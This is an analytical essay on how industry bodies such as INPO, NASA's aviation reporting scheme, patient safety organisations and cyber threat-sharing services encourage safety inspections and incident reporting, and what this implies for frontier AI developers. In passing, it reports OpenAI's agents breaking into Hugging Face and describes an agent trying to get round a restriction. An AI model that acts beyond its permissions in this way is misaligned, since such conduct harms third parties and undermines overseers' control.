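INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection alone. An inspection takes five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and looks at maintenance, engineering, training and how managers respond to mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because they encourage people to tick boxes.

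Only the utility's chief executive and site managers receive a plant's full results. If a lesson would be useful elsewhere, INPO posts it on a private website without the plant's name. But INPO warns the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants, and it encourages plants to let the NRC read their results on site. Members agree not to use INPO's information for commercial advantage, and they avoid using its documents in lawsuits.

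All this cost $99 million in 2010, a little under $1 million per reactor. INPO could match the industry's salaries, which government inspectorates usually can't, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The Oil Spill Commission found that about 40% of sites had a 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and nearly all the rest had a 3 or 4. At a yearly conference, INPO's president shows the chief executives every site's grade in a private room. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot, and others may offer to lend staff. At dinner, with everyone at the conference present, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

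### The plant that resisted

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric, shows what this pressure could and couldn't do. INPO's president, Zack Pate, later described these events in a letter to the company's board, which the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the chief executive. After the next inspection, a year later, INPO gave the plant a 5. Managers reacted so defensively that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter about it. In late 1986 the grade improved to a 4.

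On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In the company's own investigation, witnesses alleged that nearly all the control-room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. They also described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after INPO first gave it a grade of 5, and its grade had been raised by the time it shut down. This doesn't fit very well with the Oil Spill Commission's account, which says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown and that a grade of 5 triggers one. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) attributes the shutdown order to the operators' inattentiveness and to managers' failure to identify and correct it.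 INPO had been privately warning the company for over two years without getting it to fix the plant's problems.

INPO became more effective once the plant was shut. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five industry people to advise on the recovery. The company then submitted a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel, and told the NRC that the trouble was mainly at the plant rather than at headquarters. The NRC didn't accept this, and its chairman gave the company's executives "the strongest tongue-lashing" his spokesman had ever heard from him (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987).

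Pate bypassed the executives and told a committee of the company's board that headquarters had not fundamentally changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. He repeated his criticisms in the letter of January 1988. Austin resigned the next month and the chief executive retired in April, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group that draws heavily on press reports. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. A company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

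Peach Bottom gave INPO a reputation for being able to end careers, but INPO used that power only after the regulator had closed the plant and the company was losing millions of dollars a month. The case also shows the drawback of confidential inspections. Pennsylvania's governor spent months asking for information about the plant before the state ordered the company and INPO to release their files. The company appealed, and it didn't agree to give the state access to confidential material until February 1989.

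### Insurance for members only

Insurance gave operators another reason to stay in INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual they own, insures them against plant damage, decontamination costs and interruptions to power production. A separate federal scheme under the Price-Anderson Act covers harm to the public.

NEIL expects its members to belong to INPO. The Oil Spill Commission describes one exception, for an operator that promptly told NEIL it was leaving INPO and showed that it had equally good oversight elsewhere. No operator had tried this, and if one had, NEIL's board would probably have been quick to discuss ending that operator's cover. INPO has never suspended a member, but it warns that suspension would make insurance harder to get.

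NEIL's staff visit INPO's office at least once a year to read its site grades, and NEIL charges less to insure the sites with the best grades. The Oil Spill Commission calls this a "tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's advice but doesn't say how large the discount is. It may well be small compared with the cost of losing insurance altogether.

In the example of the ten firms, a safety body could stop free-riding by making its members eligible for insurance worth more than $3 million a year to them. The mutual also benefits, because it sees inspections by experts who already know the plants. The operators own both organisations, so those who would help pay for a careless plant's accident can also decide whether to keep insuring it.

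The link with insurance came after INPO's founding, so it helps explain why operators stayed but not why they joined. In an opinion piece, Devanney argues that money mattered from the start, because the accident made operators realise that Price-Anderson obliged them to help pay for one another's disasters. They had been under that obligation since 1975, as Trout points out, but had formed no effective body to police themselves before the accident. The accident therefore seems to have been necessary for INPO's founding, whether it made operators fear for their reputation or fear the cost of another disaster.

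### How voluntary was it?

No law made operators join INPO, but refusing would have been risky. The NRC could revoke a company's licence, and once insurance depended on INPO membership, an operator could hardly have left. Drawing on research by Rees and Neil Gunningham, Trout lists peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of regulation as the conditions that made self-regulation work. The government also came to rely on INPO directly. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) cites a former NRC official who says the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO.

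These inducements are weaker for a new generation of nuclear companies. Every American utility with a nuclear plant was still a member of INPO in April 2026, but of the nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for advanced reactors, many of them Silicon Valley startups, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a system designed around large reactors before the NRC had decided how to oversee small ones.

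Some of this reluctance may be temporary. Many reactor developers have only designs so far, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies outside its supplier programme. They may join when they need insurance, since Camacho reports that insurers look to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Still, the startups depend on public trust in nuclear power as much as the utilities do, and that alone hasn't persuaded most of those in the pilot scheme to join.

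The NRC plans fewer inspections, which its chairman justifies partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. He calls INPO's process far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. But if INPO's authority depends on a strict regulator, as Peach Bottom suggests, relying on INPO to justify less regulation could weaken both INPO and the NRC.

### Did the plants become safer?

American plants improved a great deal. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have made by running constantly at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91% and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

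It is difficult to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined at once, so there were no American plants outside INPO to compare with. The NRC also tightened its regulation after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and many replaced worn-out equipment such as steam generators. Operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns too, since recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive. Camacho reports that MIT researchers modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and credited its work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This is better evidence than the trend alone, but a model can't fully make up for the lack of a comparison group.

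The absence of another American meltdown since 1979 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years in that time. Even if meltdowns happened once every 4,000 reactor-years on average, the chance of seeing none over that period would be about one in three.

INPO has also missed problems. In 2002, serious corrosion was found in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, after more than 20 years of INPO membership. INPO calls this a defining moment and blames the corrosion partly on a poor safety culture, which INPO's inspections are supposed to detect. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants without enough rigour and has questioned whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial. INPO probably helped improve safety, but the record does not suggest that it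 could have replaced the NRC.

### Safety bodies among competitors

Utilities lost little by helping one another because most sold electricity in their own areas at regulated prices. A household in Philadelphia couldn't switch to a better-run plant in Georgia. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, sell to many of the same customers, who can change supplier fairly easily. If one developer has an accident, its rivals may gain business.

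Competitors can cooperate on safety. When parts of the electricity market opened to competition, nuclear operators continued to share information about equipment failures and operating problems while keeping their costs and marketing data private. But electricity is the same whoever generates it, whereas an AI developer's methods largely determine how good its product is. An engineer on loan from a rival might therefore learn something valuable even while looking only for safety problems.

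Oil companies are a closer comparison in this respect, since they compete through their technology. The Oil Spill Commission thought the industry should create a body like INPO, but expected difficulties. Drilling companies use more varied technology than nuclear plants do and keep moving to new places. They might refuse to let inspectors see confidential designs, and would want assurances that working together on safety wouldn't lead to antitrust claims. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* agrees that antitrust law is a bigger concern for oil companies than for regulated utilities. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, and the Commission insisted that the new body be separate from the oil industry's lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules.

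Frontier developers would face most of these difficulties, and their products change much faster than reactors do. INPO can visit a reactor every two years because the reactor changes little between visits. A developer might release several generations of models in that time, so inspectors would have to follow its work almost continuously.

### An AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island

Trout expects that a disaster at one AI developer could damage all of them, much as Three Mile Island damaged the nuclear industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, and the accident strengthened anti-nuclear movements as far away as Germany and Switzerland. An AI disaster would get heavy publicity, and much of the public already distrusts the technology. Trout suggests that in the worst case, the industry might collapse and people could lose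 the benefits of AI for a generation.

A developer that cuts corners would bear only part of that loss, so it has the same reason to free-ride as the ten firms in the example. Trout adds a problem that would remain even if every developer cared only about the public good. Suppose each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe to release. If six developers judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 26%, and with 20 it is 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A developer that had to convince its peers before a release would be less likely to make such a mistake, unless they all had the same blind spot.

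Competition makes matters worse, in Trout's view. A developer whose chatbot invents fewer facts will win customers, so it has good reason to pay for that research, but it gets no such reward for making a rare catastrophe less likely. Rivals can also copy safety research without paying for it, which gives each developer less reason to go first. And a startup short of money may worry more about falling behind next year than about a disaster that will probably never happen.

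Trout's evidence of neglect includes reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers thought safety research should have higher priority. Fewer of them wanted it to have "much more" priority when the survey's examples of such research included biased AI decisions, and he takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected.

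This evidence is only suggestive. Researchers' opinions about priorities don't measure what each company spends, and disbanding a team doesn't necessarily end its work. The pressure on startups has also changed since Trout wrote in 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic, for example, was not close to running out of money, though it still had to keep up with its rivals.

A developer loses little by giving away a safety technique that would earn it few extra customers. Developers might therefore share the results of catastrophe research more readily than they would share methods that make their models more useful, though they would still have to agree on who pays for the research.

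A more serious objection is that AI developers may not face the same threat to their industry. Nuclear operators had good reason to think that the public and regulators might turn against all of them, because the country had other ways to generate electricity. Trout notes that American governments of both parties increasingly treat AI as vital to the economy and national security, and he accepts that a government likely to rescue an industry is less likely to turn on it after a disaster. If developers expect to be rescued, they have less reason to spend money on one another's safety.

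### The first test, in 2026

The theory first requires that an incident at one developer hurt the others. There is little sign that Anthropic suffered after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its revenue grew fast that quarter, though more slowly than in the previous one, which can happen to a young company for many reasons. Investors later reportedly ordered far more of its shares than were on offer. Customers and investors seem to have treated the break-in as mainly OpenAI's problem. If so, OpenAI's rivals had no strong financial reason to start policing it.

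This doesn't show how they would react to a worse accident. An accident can be severe without casualties. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it frightened people because they could easily imagine a worse accident at the plant near their own town, and because a regulator had the power to close that plant. A break-in at a technology company is much less likely to make the public fear every AI model.

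Trout saw the beginnings of an INPO in the Frontier Model Forum but thought it had a very long way to go. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might get closer. Nuclear operators founded INPO in only nine months, but INPO took another eight years, and needed an NRC order to shut a plant, to show that it could help remove a member's managers.

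## Why firms report incidents or keep them quiet: aviation, hospitals and cybersecurity

INPO can find out about a problem at a nuclear plant by sending a team to look for it. Most reporting schemes have no inspectors, so they depend on members to volunteer their own bad news. A firm will do this if

B + G > C

B is what the firm saves when reporting helps it deal with its own problem, for example because an outside expert suggests a better fix. G is anything else it gains by reporting, such as a regulator's goodwill or access to other firms' reports. C is what the firm loses by reporting. The condition leaves out the report's value to everyone else, which is usually the main reason for having a scheme.

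### Five firms with a fault each

Suppose each of five firms discovers one dangerous fault a year. Reporting it costs the firm $4 million and saves it $1 million. It also saves each of the other four firms $2 million, because they can check for the same fault before it causes an accident. A firm that reports alone loses $3 million. If all five report, each firm still loses $3 million on its own report but saves $8 million through the others' reports, so it ends up $5 million better off.

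If left to themselves, all five firms will probably keep their incidents quiet. When the other four report, a firm gains $8 million by staying silent and $5 million by reporting. If none of the others report, silence still saves it $3 million. Nuclear operators faced the same free-riding problem, but theirs involved missing precautions, which are easier to spot than hidden faults.

One remedy is to make reporting cheaper. The table breaks down the $4 million. The amounts are invented because nobody has measured them for AI developers.

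| Cost of a report | $ million | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 0.5 | A short form |
| Lawsuits from people the incident harmed | 1.5 | A law that keeps reports out of court |
| Penalties from regulators | 1.0 | Immunity, or a recipient that is not the regulator |
| Lost customers and investors | 0.5 | Removing the firm's name |
| Trade secrets revealed to rivals, and weaknesses revealed to attackers | 0.5 | Leaving out technical details, or waiting until firms have fixed the fault |

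A law that kept reports out of court would cut a firm's cost of reporting to $2.5 million, but reporting saves the firm only $1 million, so it would still keep quiet. Adding immunity from regulators would cut the cost to $1.5 million, which is still too high. Removing names from the reports as well would only let the firm break even. A firm that reported when others didn't would gain only if the scheme also protected its technical secrets. A scheme that offers one or two of these protections may therefore get no more reports than a scheme that offers none.

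Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list most of the same drawbacks for AI developers. Two of them worked at Google DeepMind, and Kolt did his work on the paper there, so they had some knowledge of developers' concerns. They suggest that an incident report should describe the dangerous use of a model but leave out its design, training methods and data. They would also remove the developer's name before other developers read the report, though they concede that readers might guess it from the tests described. Guessing would often be easy because there are so few frontier developers.

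### Sharing only with firms that share

Another remedy is to give reports only to firms that contribute their own, as Kolt and colleagues propose. In the example, a firm that reported nothing would then get nothing, while a firm that contributed along with the other four would gain $5 million.

Sharing benefits firms only once enough of them have joined. Two firms that shared only with each other would each lose $1 million, because each would pay $4 million and save $3 million. Three firms would each gain $1 million. No firm wants to be among the first two, so Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers commit to the scheme together. Each would pay a deposit beforehand and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

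Members could still cheat by contributing something worthless. If a trivial report costs $0.5 million to write and the others learn nothing from it, its author gains $7.5 million, more than it would gain from an honest report. Someone has to judge whether reports are useful, which is difficult without knowing what the members left out.

Excluding a firm can also endanger its customers if members know about a serious fault and refuse to warn the firm. A sensible scheme would send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve routine reports and analysis for members, but firms would then have less reason to join.

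### Forcing firms to report

When firms lack an incentive to report, a mandate can penalize them for not reporting. The firm in the example saves $3 million by keeping quiet, so to deter it the fine has to exceed $30 million if the authority discovers one hidden fault in ten, or $300 million if it discovers one in a hundred.

Firms can also avoid a duty to report problems by not looking for them. Kolt and colleagues warn that legally requiring developers to disclose safety test results may deter some from testing rigorously. A mandate should therefore work better for events that outsiders are likely to notice anyway, such as a break-in at another company, than for near misses that only a careful firm would find.

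### When the insurer reads the reports

Suppose the five firms are protected well enough that a report costs each one only $0.5 million, so all of them report. They then form an insurance pool that raises a firm's premium by $1 million for each fault it reports. Reporting now costs a firm $1.5 million and saves it $1 million, so the firms stop reporting. The pool has less information about its members than before, and the firms have more accidents because they no longer learn from one another.

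The pool had good reason to raise the premium, since a firm with many faults is probably riskier, and charging every firm the same price can drive careful firms away. But accurate prices and frank reports are hard to get together if the same people set the premiums and handle the reports.

Firms may worry even more about losing their insurance cover. Liability policies often exclude claims arising from problems the firm knew about before the policy began, and a written report can prove that it knew. Many policies also forbid the firm from admitting liability without the insurer's consent, and a lawyer might see a frank accident report sent to rivals as an admission.

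Other policy terms encourage reporting. Firms must usually tell their insurer promptly about any incident that may lead to a claim, and they can lose their cover if they delay. Insurance therefore tends to make firms report serious incidents to their insurer and keep them from everyone else.

A pool can reduce the conflict by having a separate body receive the reports, remove names and pass the lessons to all members, while the pool sets premiums from claims and independent inspections. The nuclear operators' mutual does something similar when it reads INPO's overall grade for each site. An inspector can give a good grade to a plant that reports many near misses, and may count the reports in its favour.

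The pool could promise in its policies not to raise a member's premium or refuse renewal because of a near miss the member reported within, say, ten days. The promise would not cover incidents the member concealed. A discount for taking part in the reporting scheme would also help, provided it didn't depend on the number of reports.

Each of these arrangements makes the pool less able to spot a careless member early. This would matter most to a pool that covered only catastrophes, since it would have few claims to learn from. Inspection grades seem the best compromise, because the pool can learn something about each member without charging it more for every incident it reports.

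### Aviation: a recipient that can't punish

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood the approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

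The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which understood aircraft and had no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

Anyone involved in a flight, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may call for more details. They then remove the names, return the part of the form that identifies the sender, and put many of the reports in a public database. They also send warnings about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

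The FAA promises not to use incident reports sent to NASA to punish people. If it learns of a violation another way, it will still waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was accidental and the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

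A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed has a lot to gain from reporting it. A report takes perhaps half an hour and may save the pilot's licence, so it is worth filing even if nobody learns anything from it. The scheme received about 400 reports a month in its early years and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s.

Many airlines also run their own schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. An employee reports to a small committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union, and the committee tries to agree on what to do. If it accepts the report, the FAA won't punish the employee, and the airline usually won't either. The committee rejects reports that involve crimes, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification.

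This scheme depends on trust between the airline and its staff. American Airlines pioneered it in the 1990s, but in 2008 the company and its pilots' union couldn't agree about discipline, and the pilots' programme lapsed for a time. The same year, a federal court in Kentucky ruled that people suing over a Comair crash could obtain the airline's safety reports. The FAA's promise not to punish pilots didn't bind a judge in a civil case.

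Airlines can also report their own violations to the FAA in return for leniency, but a company may still be profiting from the problem it reports. Reports by individual pilots mostly avoid this risk, because a pilot's mistake is usually over by the time the pilot reports it. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for several days with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor. It later paid a $7.5 million penalty. Any immunity for companies should therefore depend on their fixing the problem at once.

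Plentiful reports and data don't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined existing records from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted 85 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had been within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

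### Hospitals: protection from lawsuits

American hospitals have more reason than pilots to fear lawsuits. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created patient safety organisations. These bodies collect reports from many hospitals, look for common causes and send back advice.

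A hospital joins by signing a contract with one of the organisations. The reports it prepares for that organisation and the analysis it gets back are then privileged, so a patient suing the hospital generally can't obtain them or use them in court. The act also forbids hospitals from punishing staff for reporting in good faith. It doesn't protect ordinary medical records, so patients can still find out what treatment they received and sue over it.

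By 2019, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, according to a survey by the inspector general of the US health department. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. Hospitals that had stayed out commonly said it would duplicate safety work they were already doing. Uncertainty about the legal protection was another problem for both hospitals and the organisations.

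Hospitals had reason to be uncertain whether their incident reports would stay confidential. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that patients could still obtain records of harmful incidents, because voters had added that right to the state constitution. State laws also require hospitals to report some incidents to regulators, and hospitals can't make a compulsory report confidential by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation. A hospital's lawyer therefore has to decide whether each document belongs in the compulsory system or the confidential one before anyone knows whether a patient will sue.

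Congress tried to get more hospitals to join patient safety organisations. Under the 2010 health reform law, insurers selling policies on the new public marketplaces may contract with a hospital of more than 50 beds only if it works with one of these organisations. Regulators later let hospitals qualify through other safety programmes. This was reasonable if the other programmes were as good, but it let hospitals keep their contracts with marketplace insurers without sharing their incident reports.

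A hospital that joins may still have little to share. In 2012 the same inspector general published a comparison of hospitals' internal reports with harm that reviewers had found in Medicare patients' records. Staff had reported only 14% of the harmful events. For another 62%, staff hadn't thought the event was something they should report. Immunity does little to get such events reported, because people don't fear reporting an incident they haven't recognised. Frontier developers may have the same difficulty with agents, since an engineer might treat an agent's attempt to get round a restriction as an ordinary bug.

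### Cybersecurity: many readers and few contributors

Information about hackers should be easier to share, because a company can warn others about a malicious website without admitting that anyone broke into its own systems. Since the late 1990s, American industries have set up information sharing and analysis centres, through which banks, for example, warn one another about attacks. The federal government also runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends technical clues, such as a hacker's internet address, directly between organisations' computers.

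The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes several legal risks of sharing cybersecurity information. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that follow the act's rules are protected from liability, including under antitrust law, and what they share is exempt from public-records requests. They must first remove irrelevant personal information. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the act restricts how regulators can use the information. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the strongest protection applies to information sent through designated government channels and covers lawsuits over the sharing itself, so a customer whose data a hacker stole can still sue over the theft.

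Despite these protections, most organisations have left the federal service. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, counted 304 participants in 2020 and 105 in 2024. The number of non-federal participants fell from 252 to 87. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each remaining participant.

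A few contributors supply most of the service's information. It shared about 9.9 million indicators and defensive measures in 2021 but only 0.8 million in 2022, after one federal agency stopped contributing. In 2024 the total rose from about 1 million to more than 10 million, mainly because of one private company, which supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. The company is a cybersecurity platform that passes on information from its own customers, so the material originally came from more than one source, but the service would still lose most of it if the company left.

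Any participant can read the clues without contributing, so free-riding is easy. According to CRS, the service mainly shares information provided by government agencies. It also becomes less useful when few members contribute. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) attributed the information's poor quality partly to how few participants shared anything, and also to staff shortages and delays in receiving technical standards. In 2017 the inspector general had found that the service emphasised speed and volume but lacked the context that defenders needed. For example, a list of suspicious addresses is of limited use to defenders who don't know what the attackers did with them.

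The participants that gave feedback for the 2025 audit found the service useful, but they were only 10 of the 135 that DHS OIG approached and may have been the most enthusiastic. DHS OIG says the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the service, didn't do enough to recruit members. Some of those that left may have preferred to get their warnings elsewhere. The 2015 act's protections were in force throughout the decline, so legal fears probably don't explain most of it. Reducing the drawbacks of joining a scheme won't attract firms if they gain too little from it.

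### What happened when the protection lapsed

Congress set the 2015 act to expire after ten years and did not renew it on time. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). If firms share mainly because the law protects them, they should have shared less during the lapses.

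Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about hackers, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more. This seems plausible, because companies with agreements and working computer links already in place would find it easier to continue than newcomers would to start.

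The lapses are a weak test of whether legal protection matters, because six weeks is a short time and companies may have expected Congress to restore the law. The renewal signed in February was retroactive to September 2025, according to Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*. A company that shared information in October 2025 couldn't have been sure that a renewal would be retroactive, though its lawyers might have guessed it would be.

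Trade groups are more worried than Daniel. In November 2026, thirty-five of them asked congressional leaders to extend the cyber sharing law for ten years, arguing that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* quotes the letter). Their members would benefit from immunity whether or not it made them share more.

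As of late November 2026, the act was due to expire on 11 December. The House had included an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, was blocking a separate long-term renewal. He wanted it to ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A firm deciding whether to build a reporting system has to consider that it may lose its legal protection over a dispute unrelated to reporting.

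The act also fits AI incidents imperfectly. According to Bureaucracy Times, a November 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that uncertainty about liability was a main reason firms were reluctant to share information about AI tools. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. An agent that misbehaves without a hacker's involvement is even further from what Congress had in mind in 2015.

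AI cybersecurity schemes already rely on the US cyber information-sharing law. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say that Gold Eagle, a US Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, would be "fundamentally at risk" without it. Mondaq suggests that antitrust officials' 2014 guidance on cyber threat sharing could also be a model for some technical exchanges between AI developers.

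In 2022 Congress also passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. The agency in charge missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which was still under White House review in November 2026. CRS sees the voluntary and compulsory systems as complementary, because the 2015 act helps firms prevent attacks, while reports under the 2022 law provide information about attacks that have already happened.

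### Why staff report when their employers don't

NASA gets thousands of reports a month from individuals, while federal officials struggle to get companies to send even anonymous technical clues. The reports differ in many ways, but part of the explanation is that employees and employers have different things to gain and lose by reporting.

A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign may benefit from getting it fixed, since they may land there again next week, and reporting may also protect their licence. Any legal bills or lost customers fall on the airline. A company's decision to report usually goes through its lawyers, whose job is to protect the company. They can easily see how a report might be used against it, and they have no particular reason to consider what rivals would learn from it.

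Removing names from reports also hides individuals better than companies. A pilot's report could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies develop leading AI models.

Staff don't always report incidents. In a study of 26 American hospitals, Milch and colleagues (2006) found that nurses filed nearly half of the incident reports and doctors fewer than 2%. Nurses greatly outnumber doctors, but not by enough to explain the gap. Doctors are more exposed to lawsuits and may see less benefit in filing a report.

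A neutral body that accepted reports directly from AI developers' staff might hear about near misses companies would keep to themselves. It would have less to offer engineers than NASA offers pilots, because AI engineers aren't licensed and a regulator therefore has no suspension to waive. Engineers are more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing trade secrets, and a regulator's promise of leniency wouldn't prevent either. The scheme would need legal protection against retaliation by employers and a recipient that could keep technical secrets.

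### What the number of reports can show

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents a year and reports eight, while another has 40 and reports four. Ranking them by number of reports would make the first look twice as dangerous, even though it had a quarter as many incidents. If an authority published that ranking, the first developer would have a good reason to report less.

Trends in the number of reports are misleading in the same way. Reports to NASA grew twentyfold over decades in which airline accident rates fell. The tenfold rise in clues shared through the federal cybersecurity service in 2024 came mainly from one new participant.

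NASA's reports also overrepresent certain mistakes. A pilot has more reason to report a violation that a controller probably saw than one that nobody noticed, because only the first is likely to lead to a penalty. The reports can't show how common each kind of mistake is, but they set a minimum. If 50 pilots describe the same confusing instruction, at least some of them were confused by it. A safety analyst can look for the cause without knowing how many others said nothing, and one good report may be enough to start investigating a new hazard.

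To estimate how many incidents go unreported, an authority needs a second source that doesn't depend on the reporting scheme, such as the patient records that the Medicare reviewers read. Suppose an AI scheme receives reports of 100 incidents in a year, and journalists and outside researchers separately uncover 20. If only five of those 20 had also been reported to the scheme, it seems to be capturing about a quarter of incidents, so the true total would be around 400.

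This calculation assumes that developers are equally likely to report incidents whether or not outsiders discover them. But developers are probably more willing to report incidents they expect to become public anyway. If so, the scheme captures less than a quarter of all incidents, and the total is higher than 400.

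## What AI developers now share, and who has joined

By December 2026, frontier developers had signed three voluntary agreements about safety, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body. Members promise to provide information, accept outside checks or improve their internal controls, but not to help pay for one another's losses.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working with their experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover and what legal protection they needed. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can share three kinds of information:

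- Vulnerabilities are flaws that make a model unsafe. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, hacking, or acting without human control.

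Members share information only with each other, and sharing is voluntary. The Forum had already tried something similar on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models, the Forum notified researchers at the other companies. This was easy to start with because both companies had decided to publish anyway.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on questions that could come from either a scientist or someone planning an attack. The update didn't say how many reports members had exchanged, which companies had contributed, or whether a warning had prevented any harm. Outsiders can't tell whether all members contribute or one or two supply nearly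 everything, as happened in the federal cybersecurity service.

Some incidents also don't fit the three categories well. For example, an engineer might accidentally leave a model's test environment connected to the internet. Nobody has attacked the model, and it may have no new flaw. The developer could report a capability of concern if the model hacks a real company, but if it does nothing, a cautious lawyer might conclude that the agreement doesn't cover the mistake. Other developers would still benefit from knowing about it, because they run similar tests.

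The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed developers' disclosures in late 2025. It described the use of the Forum's agreement as "unclear" and found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones, and Google DeepMind said it would "aim" to share information about models that posed a serious danger to the public.

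Developers were more forthcoming about customers' misuse of their models. OpenAI had published eight reports on such misuse since early 2024, and Anthropic had published two in 2025. These reports are useful, but they are also relatively easy to publish, because catching foreign hackers makes a company look vigilant. Companies have less incentive to disclose their own mistakes, such as leaving monitoring off, because doing so makes them look careless.

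### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

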